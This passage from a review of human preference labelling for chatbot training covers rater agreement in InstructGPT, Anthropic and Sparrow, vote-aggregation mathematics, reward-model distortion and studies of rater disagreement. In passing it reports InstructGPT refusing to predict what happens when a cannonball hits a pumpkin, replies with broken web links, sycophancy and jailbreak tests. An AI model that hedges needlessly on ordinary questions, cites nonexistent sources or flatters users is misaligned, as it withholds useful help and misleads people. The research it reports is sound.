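Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a similar method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs. The researchers compared these answers with their own, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement, and also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts.

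Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, citing the statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Extension is the best single fit, but in the same passage Ouyang and colleagues also name the preferences of the raters and of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used, and they do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap may mean little, because the two groups may have judged different comparisons. But OpenAI had not selected the second group for matching the researchers, and its members still agreed with one another more often, so agreement among raters is a poor sign that they are applying the researchers' judgment to new comparisons.

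OpenAI also changed its criteria for the better response, telling raters to put helpfulness to the user first while it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If a user asked how to pick a neighbour's lock, raters could unanimously prefer a clear explanation under the first instruction and a refusal under the second.

Some of OpenAI's instructions to raters probably affected the model in unintended ways. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging came partly from telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the raters were following their instructions, and more agreement among them would not have helped.

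### Letting raters interpret the words

Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked people hired online to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. For "helpful" and "harmless", they wrote, "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement. It hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

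The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters about 63% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77% agreement in the summary project.

Coyne considers this the evidence role, because Anthropic chose raters for the quality of their thinking and then let them judge for themselves. On that reading, 63% agreement with the researchers is not in itself a failure, since there is little point in consulting independent raters who can only repeat what the researchers already believe. However, Bai and colleagues call the figure "poor", which makes sense only if the raters were supposed to match the researchers, or if both groups were trying to reach the same answer.

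It is also unclear what the labels were evidence of. They had an obvious weakness as evidence about facts, because raters often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. They were also limited as evidence about public opinion, because the sample was small and consisted largely of prolific workers in the United States. Bai and colleagues don't claim that the labels show either. They say that they let raters' common sense define good behaviour to test a training method, and that they avoided the question of how a deployed assistant should behave. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build the datasets for deployed assistants, with more of society having a say.

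### Agreement that comes from the instructions

DeepMind tried to give raters a more definite question. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow using 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies.

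To test the value of specific rules, DeepMind collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every harm rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed more on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule, such as the one against threats (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53), than on whether it had broken the general rule (0.37).

Raters who were trying to break the general rule found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific harm rules covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. A developer who dropped the general rule because raters agreed less about it would have had more reliable labels but missed those harms.

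Coyne classifies rater agreement in Sparrow as evidence, since whether a reply breaks a rule is close to a factual question. This describes the raters' task reasonably well, but the researchers chose the rules, with advice from legal and other experts, and someone could reasonably reject a policy such as "Do not offer financial advice". High agreement that Sparrow gave financial advice would not show whether it should give such advice. Glaese and colleagues accept that the same method could enforce harmful rules just as easily, and they call for affected groups to have more say in writing the rules.

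Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one view set out in guidelines, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the guidelines need work. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so disagreement may reflect either a real difference of belief or an error, and an agreement score can't distinguish the two.

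In one experiment, 60 people were randomly assigned to three groups of 20, and all of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and any two members gave the same label 73.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 93.7% in the second group, which applied detailed guidelines, and 72.5% in the third, which had only a short definition of hate speech. Much of the agreement in the first and third groups was due to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.20 and 0.15 in those groups, compared with 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines.

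Because the posts were the same and the groups were random, the guidelines almost certainly caused the difference. Guidelines that drew the line elsewhere could presumably have produced similar agreement on different labels. Such agreement is still useful to a platform that wants to treat its users consistently, and publishing the guidelines lets outsiders see and criticise the view behind the labels. But the agreement is only evidence that raters followed the guidelines, which need a separate defence.

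The third group also disagreed about mostly the same posts as the first, so people given only a brief definition seem to rely on their own opinions. Anthropic's raters were probably in a similar position. Röttger and colleagues warn that a developer who doesn't choose between the two approaches ends up with data that neither represents the range of opinion properly nor reflects a single view. A proper survey is expensive, and they mention a study that had 641 people label toxic language, but on only 15 examples.

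### When the roles get mixed up

Coyne describes three ways a pipeline can go wrong by confusing the roles. The first is self-defeat, where one part of the process works against another. His example is OpenAI's screening test, which checked whether candidates flagged the same speech as the researchers. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, because it wanted a team that could recognise such speech across many groups and the law prevented it from hiring by demographics. In asking this, OpenAI treated raters as people who know things the researchers don't. But a rater who noticed a slur the researchers had missed would have lost marks on the flagging test for the same knowledge that helped them on this question.

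The conflict is real but milder than Coyne suggests. If the researchers wanted to respect what various groups find offensive, hiring people who know this falls under Coyne's exception for designers who follow an outside standard. The mistake would then be using the researchers' labels to test for that knowledge. Coyne's other example is weaker. He says Anthropic made its raters less independent by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems.

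Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions lead raters to take on different roles. Coyne cites OpenAI's instruction to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose standards to apply. The example is a little unfair, because OpenAI also defined all three words and explained how to trade them off. But for borderline cases, it told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater could therefore apply OpenAI's definitions to most pairs and personal taste to the close ones, and the labels would not show which standard was used.

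Coyne thinks fragmentation may partly explain why agreement is often low. That is possible, but low agreement can't establish it. In the hate-speech experiment, people who were clearly asked for their personal view agreed hardly more than those given the vague definition.

Misattribution means misdescribing the raters' role to the public. Suppose a company removes every panellist who disagrees with its staff, then announces that a panel of ordinary people decided how its chatbot should talk about Churchill. The company has kept control while appearing to share responsibility. Coyne considers this especially serious because people harmed by the chatbot's answers might blame the panel.

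### Separate pipelines for separate questions

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and wrote that it was still unclear how to collect feedback on highly subjective values without bias. Coyne proposes no longer using one process for everything. Developers could decide a chatbot's tone themselves, since its style is their product. People with relevant knowledge could judge whether a medication dose is correct, and a sample of the community could show what people find offensive. Politically controversial questions would go to representatives of the public.

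This would improve the handling of the Churchill pair, where the five raters had to answer two questions with one vote. Historians could check what each reply says about the Bengal famine, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should pass judgment on Churchill at all.

Anthropic and DeepMind collected separate labels for separate qualities. But a chatbot can give only one reply, so the developer has to combine the scores. The choice of formula can matter a lot, as Sparrow shows. When it chose among several candidate replies, it multiplied a preference score by a rule score. An average reply has a preference score of 0.5, and a reply one point better on the reward model's scale has 0.73. The rule score is the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of 23 rules, which is the 23rd root of their product.

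A well-liked reply that is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the last gets a rule score of 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82, and a total of 0.73 × 0.82, or about 0.60. An average reply that is certain to follow every rule gets 0.50 and loses. This case is simplified, and in practice Sparrow broke the targeted rule in only 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so. Still, the formula sets how much popularity can make up for a broken rule, and the raters had no say in that. Glaese and colleagues point out that developers can change the weights later. With a single "better" label, each rater decides the weights privately and nobody can adjust them.

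Coyne acknowledges the weighting problem and replies that the framework should treat it as another question to be settled by designers, evidence or representatives. But somebody then has to choose the role for that question, which raises the same difficulty again. The difficulty also arises with the original assignments. Coyne says the right role depends mainly on what kind of standard lies behind a question, and that evidence is the wrong role where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. But people dispute whether moral questions have such a standard. Those who think they do will want well-informed judges, while others may want a vote. Having a correct answer doesn't always decide the role either. There is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but Coyne would still let representatives decide whether a chatbot should state it or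 decline to answer.

Neither InstructGPT's raters nor Anthropic's met Coyne's conditions for authority. Ouyang and colleagues say that their contractors did not represent the people their models would affect, and Anthropic chose its raters for their writing. Coyne finds the authority role mainly in research proposals such as jury learning, where a developer chooses whose labels count and in what proportion, and to some extent in Collective Constitutional AI, where an outside group chooses the model's principles.

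Even with a properly chosen panel, the developer would normally decide which questions to send it. The developer could classify "Should the chatbot judge Churchill?" as a matter of tone and answer it without consulting the panel.

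## Mathematical results on when majorities are right and what they discard

The best-known mathematical argument for following a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If raters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller panel's, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

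Suppose three raters are each independently right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time, and adding more raters makes it worse. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether raters are usually right or usually wrong, because raters who are each right 70% of the time split as often as raters who are each wrong 70% of the time.

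The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) identifies the controversial premise as the claim that a correct answer exists. The answer has to be correct independently of how the group votes, so the theorem can support the evidential claim but not the constitutive one. A society's own norms could serve as the standard if they were settled before the vote, so people who don't believe in objective moral facts can use the theorem too. According to the entry, the real problem in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Which reply about Churchill is better?" is at least as ambiguous. Even if it has a correct answer, nobody has an answer key for checking whether raters are right more than half the time on such questions.

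### When raters share their errors

Keeping raters apart does not make their errors independent. Two people who never meet may still misjudge a reply for the same reason, such as a misleading source that both have read or a habit of trusting fluent prose. Survey statisticians express the resulting loss as an effective number of raters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two raters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

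With 100 raters and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the effective number of raters is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Ten raters would give about 3.6, and a million would give just under 5, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The formula measures how steady the panel's average is, and a steady average can still be wrong. Suppose raters have to pick the more accurate of two replies. In five out of six pairs, the accurate reply is also better written, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the sixth, the inaccurate reply is better written, and each rater picks the accurate one only 20% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if each rater were 70% accurate on every pair. No panel, however large, can do better than 83.3%, because a large panel is almost certain to be wrong on the sixth pair.

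The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general version of this result. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. The entry also explains why Condorcet's two assumptions, that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are hard to satisfy together. Votes are independent only when everything the voters share is held fixed, including any misleading evidence, and voters who share misleading evidence are probably wrong more often than right.

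Raters also differ in ability. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the first rater alone. But the developer would need to know which rater is best, usually without an answer key.

### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate error rates from the answers alone. Their problem was patient records, where the true answer was unavailable. The same method works for raters who label replies "harmful" or "fine". Each rater has two error rates, one for calling harmful replies fine and one for calling fine replies harmful. The calculation goes as follows:

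1. Start from the votes. If two of three raters called a reply harmful, treat its probability of being harmful as two-thirds.
2. Estimate how common harmful replies are. If the probabilities for 200 replies add up to 40, the estimate is 20%.
3. Estimate each rater's error rates as if these probabilities were right. If the replies that one rater called fine account for 10 of the 40, that rater misses 25% of harmful replies.
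4. Recalculate each reply's probability. Multiply the overall rate of harmful replies by each rater's estimated chance of giving the label they gave if the reply is harmful. Do the same for "fine", then scale the two results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can go against the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two labels, 1 and 2, where 20% of items are truly 1 and 80% are truly 2. Two mediocre raters choose 1 and a better rater chooses 2. If the truth is 1, the raters give their respective answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If the truth is 2, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8.

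Label 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

Label 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After scaling, label 1 has a probability of only 11%, despite winning the vote. This is partly because label 2 is more common. If the two labels were equally common, label 1 would have a probability of 34%, so the more reliable third rater would still outweigh the other two.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on word meanings, using up to 25 crowdsourced labels for each use of a word. It gave a confident answer for most uses, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and collecting the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. The method can also use strongly biased raters, since someone who is nearly always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as someone who is nearly always right. A rater who says "harmful" 90% of the time regardless of the truth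 has no effect on the result.

But the method usually starts from the votes. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers, the model can't separate "the truth from the lies". An honest bias that most raters share causes the same problem. If most raters prefer the longer reply, the model will treat "longer" as correct and give low reliability estimates to the raters who checked the facts.

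Assuming that a contested label has a single true answer can turn a split among raters into near certainty. Suppose 100 raters divide 60–40 in favour of reply A about Churchill, under a model in which each rater is right 60% of the time. If both replies were equally likely to be correct before the vote, A's 20-vote lead makes the odds in its favour (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene labels with the raw shares of raters choosing each label on DICES, two sets of chatbot conversations that many people judged for safety. The two diverged even in the set where each conversation had many ratings from the same people, so sparse data can't be the whole explanation. As the paper points out, this doesn't prove that the raw shares are correct. Dawid–Skene is designed to find one true class rather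 than to describe how opinion divides.

A later method called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the chance that a rater is correct as 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is close to zero, every rater has about a 50% chance of being correct, whatever their ability. If raters split evenly because their values differ, GLAD would therefore treat the item as a very difficult question that has a correct answer.

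### Finding out what a culture believes

Anthropologists who ask villagers about illness face a similar problem, because they know neither the villagers' shared answers nor which villagers know them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed a solution, now known as cultural consensus theory. They assume that everyone shares one answer key, that people answer independently, and that each person's chance of knowing the answer, which they call competence, is the same for every question.

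Suppose two people with competences D₁ and D₂ answer true-or-false questions. They both know the answer with probability D₁D₂, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match half the time. So the share of matching answers, M, is:

M = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

Rearranging gives 2M − 1 = D₁D₂. In other words, matches corrected for guessing equal the product of the two competences. (For questions with L options, the left side becomes (LM − 1)/(L − 1).)

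One pair isn't enough to find two unknown competences, but three people form three pairs, which are enough to find all three competences without an answer key. Say the first and second people match on 86% of questions, the first and third on 77%, and the second and third on 74%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first person's competence, 0.81, so that person's competence is 0.9. The others are 0.8 and 0.6.

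The next step is to infer the answers, giving more weight to more competent people. For true-or-false questions, the weight of a person with competence D is the logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D), so the person with a competence of 0.9 counts about twice as much as the one with 0.6.

With more people, the numbers won't fit perfectly, so Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the competences that fit best. Factor analysis explains a table of correlations with a small number of underlying quantities, called factors. If there is one shared culture, a single factor should explain most of the pattern and be several times larger than the next, and everyone should have a positive score on it.

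The researchers first tried the method on questions with known answers, giving 41 students a general knowledge test of 40 true-or-false items. The competences they calculated from matches alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method got 39 of the 40 answers right. The exception was an item saying that an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which most students thought was true, though the star was Kirk Douglas.

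Romney and colleagues then analysed interviews from a town in Guatemala. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second explained 8%. But when people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. The researchers concluded that the townspeople did not share a set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although many writers had assumed that such beliefs were part of Latin American culture.

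The contagion results also show that a culture can pass the test and still be wrong. Seventeen of the 24 people said, wrongly, that polio was not contagious. The method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, so it almost certainly recorded polio as not contagious. That may well describe local belief correctly, which is all the method is meant to recover. A developer who used the answer key for medical advice would be misusing it.

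For preference labels, the factor test could be more useful than the answer key. A developer could run the test before pooling labels, and a result like the one for hot and cold remedies would be a reason not to calculate a single answer. Passing the test would show that raters share a standard, though that standard might be "longer is better". Romney and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" from their theory and say that such data need other models.

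The cut-off is also a matter of judgment. A common rule is that the first factor should be at least three times the size of the second, but in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), a cultural consensus model performed well on some datasets that fell short of this. Later versions of the theory allow for more than one culture. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) presents a model that can find several "ground truths" when groups hold incompatible beliefs. This model could describe two camps of Churchill raters accurately, but the developer would still have to decide which camp's answer the chatbot should give.

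### The surprisingly popular answer

A different approach is to ask people to predict what others will say. Dražen Prelec of MIT and his colleagues use these predictions to find cases where a minority knows something the majority doesn't. Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is the state's largest and most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

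Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and 35 say no. Those who say yes predict, on average, that 90% of people will say yes. Those who say no know about Harrisburg but also know that most people don't, so they predict 80% yes. The average prediction is 86.5% yes. "No" received 35% of the answers, far more than the predicted 13.5%, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer, and it is the correct one. A majority vote would have chosen "yes", and so would weighting people by how often they agree with the rest.

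Prelec had earlier used the same comparison in the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring system that rewards people more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that under this system people do best by saying what they believe, not what they expect others to say. It describes the system as particularly useful for subjective opinions, which nobody can verify. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the score to train language models to be less sycophantic, computing it over groups of 64 responses.

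The meaning of a surprisingly popular answer is less clear for a question of values. The minority may know a relevant fact. For example, raters who have read about the Bengal famine may prefer reply B and realise that most other raters haven't read about it. The surprise would then reflect real information, as it does with Harrisburg.

People may also hide their views. If many raters privately dislike a chatbot that judges historical figures but assume they are alone, B will be more popular than predicted. This is a useful discovery about opinion, but it doesn't show that B is better.

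The method might have helped the reformer in the attic example, who thought it mattered that the servants were cold. If her 950 neighbours predicted that nobody would say so, a single vote would make her answer surprisingly popular. But a single vote could do the same for the view that red-haired guests deserve colder rooms. Comparing votes with predictions picks out opinions that the majority hasn't noticed, but without an underlying fact, it can't distinguish moral insight from eccentricity. The 2017 paper on peer predictions used questions with answers that researchers could check, such as state capitals and whether skin lesions were malignant, so its results don't show whether the method can identify moral insight.

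### One score for a divided group

All these methods estimate an answer that individual votes may obscure. Ordinary reward modelling pools the votes, which loses information even when no rater has made a mistake.

A 60–40 split in favour of reply A gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater wavers, choosing A six times out of ten, or 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the two cases, because waverers would repeat their first answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while raters with fixed preferences would always repeat it. Users who waver probably don't mind much which reply they get, but in a divided population a chatbot that always gives A would disappoint the same 40% every time.

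With three or more replies, the reward model may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting method that here scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to another.

Suppose the five Churchill raters also see reply C, which refuses to discuss historical figures. The three who want a clear answer rank the replies A, B, C. The two who think a chatbot shouldn't judge people rank them B, C, A.

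| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives a verdict | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: describes both sides | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: refuses | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to a refusal. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out the refusal, A would have scored higher than B.

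One could defend this result because B is everybody's first or second choice, but the developer probably never decided to use a rule that favours compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards strategic voting. If the three supporters of A falsely ranked the refusal above B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Condorcet also discovered that majority voting can produce a cycle. If three equal groups of raters rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Borda counts are all 50%, so the reward model gives the three replies equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. The cycle is a worse problem for the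 constitutive claim, because if majorities made replies better, A would be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

### How much average welfare can be lost

Comparisons show which reply a person prefers but give little information about how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users each lost one point of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% each gained ten, mentioning the grant would raise the average benefit by 1.2 points but lose the vote four to one.

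Pooling people's comparisons ranks replies by average benefit if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every reply. It fails when a particular reply matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't think average benefit is always the right goal, because it gives extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

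In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply and chooses between replies according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β sets how consistent these choices are. When β is 5, a user who gets a benefit of 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the first 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers.

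When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40% of the benefit they could have had, even if the developer collects infinitely many comparisons.

A simple population shows why. About 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. When β is 5, the special reply wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the difference is so small for the large group that they vote against it only somewhat more often than not. Every pair of replies splits about 50–50, so the data can't distinguish the special reply from the others, even though its average benefit is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

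Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training puts no limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion at β = 5 is above 2.5 but no more than about 6.4. With a drift limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but ranks the replies the chatbot will actually use in the wrong order. If developers choose which replies to pair in certain other ways, the distortion has no upper limit.

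An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without a drift limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of giving each reply a score. With the five Churchill raters and no drift limit, it would always choose A. In the three-way cycle, it would give each reply a third of the time. It still can't detect the special reply in the 20–80 population, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information.

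These are worst cases, and they don't show how much benefit typical training loses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the starting model itself, as is common. Their measure also assumes that one person's benefit of 0.5 is worth the same as another's, which is itself a moral assumption when the label is contested. Even so, the results undermine the idea that a reward model represents what is best for people on average. They also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, because these fit the same model to users' votes. In the worst case, another chatbot on the list could be several times more useful to the average user than the top-ranked one.

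### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns an average and a spread for each reply, and another learns the probability of each of several score levels. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had, affects how people judge the reply. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain.

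They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² on the combined data revealed the mix of standards, even though the data didn't label which standard each comparison used.

The researchers then tested the models on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. The version with score levels did so 32% of the time when it ranked replies by their average score, but only 13% of the time when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the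 ordinary model.

Ranking by the bottom of the range makes sense for avoiding harm. On the Churchill pair, it would give the raters who most dislike a reply nearly a veto, and the developer would need a reason to think this fair.

The spread also combines several kinds of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat both a rater's momentary errors and lasting differences between raters as hidden context, so a reply can have a wide spread because individual raters waver or because raters consistently disagree with one another. In the version with an average and a spread, a 60–40 split between two replies fixes only the ratio of the gap between their averages to the spread, at about 0.25. The averages could be close together with a small spread, or far apart with a large one. Comparisons with other replies can narrow the possibilities, but telling wavering from lasting disagreement requires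 repeated judgments from the same people.

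## Rating studies of how far people agree with each other and with themselves

Raters disagree about a large share of ordinary chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of replies as divided if raters disagreed about which was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. Some raters strongly preferred one reply while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

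The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. A pair can have more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
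| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not raters' mistakes. Contested labels are most likely to be among the refusals. When one MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply listed some and the other said there were none. HelpSteer2 has almost no pairs like this, so the share of contested labels depends heavily on which prompts a dataset includes.

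The evidence that raters disagree because of taste rather than error is weaker than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies instead of asking the raters. They also coded only the pairs on which raters disagreed, so if most pairs differ in length, length would appear to be a cause even if the raters had clicked at random.

### Whether a reward model can spot a split

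A reward model could still be useful on divided pairs if it gave the two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by calculating how often a divided pair had a smaller gap in scores than an agreed pair, a measure called AUROC. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models got between 40% and 49%, even when the researchers trained them on every rater's label.

The proposed remedy gives each reply an average score and a spread, as distributional preference learning does, but also uses how strongly raters preferred one reply over the other. The model predicts a tie if the two replies' scores differ by less than 0.5 points, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and a strong preference if they differ by more.

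Suppose reply A about Churchill scores 0.3 points higher than reply B on average. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, then under the model 60% of raters would call the pair a tie and 34% would slightly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 2, 27% would strongly prefer A and 18% would strongly prefer B. Ratings of preference strength therefore help distinguish indifference from conflict between two camps, which a simple choice between A and B can't do.

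This model ranked divided and agreed pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual raters' choices as well as ordinary models did. A second version, which predicts how likely a reply is to receive each score from 1 to 5 and flags replies likely to get both 1s and 5s, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. That is better than guessing, but a developer who relied on it would miss many contested labels.

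Zhang and colleagues also used the second version to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots. On 21 of these prompts, some replies complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the compliant reply. A chatbot with a policy of refusing such requests would therefore lose marks.

### Asking the same person again

A rater who disagrees with others might also give a different answer if asked again later. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no settled opinion and to answer because someone had asked.

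Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference labels are often inconsistent, even when they come from the same person. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts in PRISM that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then narrowed these to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and sorted them into four types.

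| Type of answer | Example, with one rater's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
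| Measurement artifact: the task has gone wrong | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
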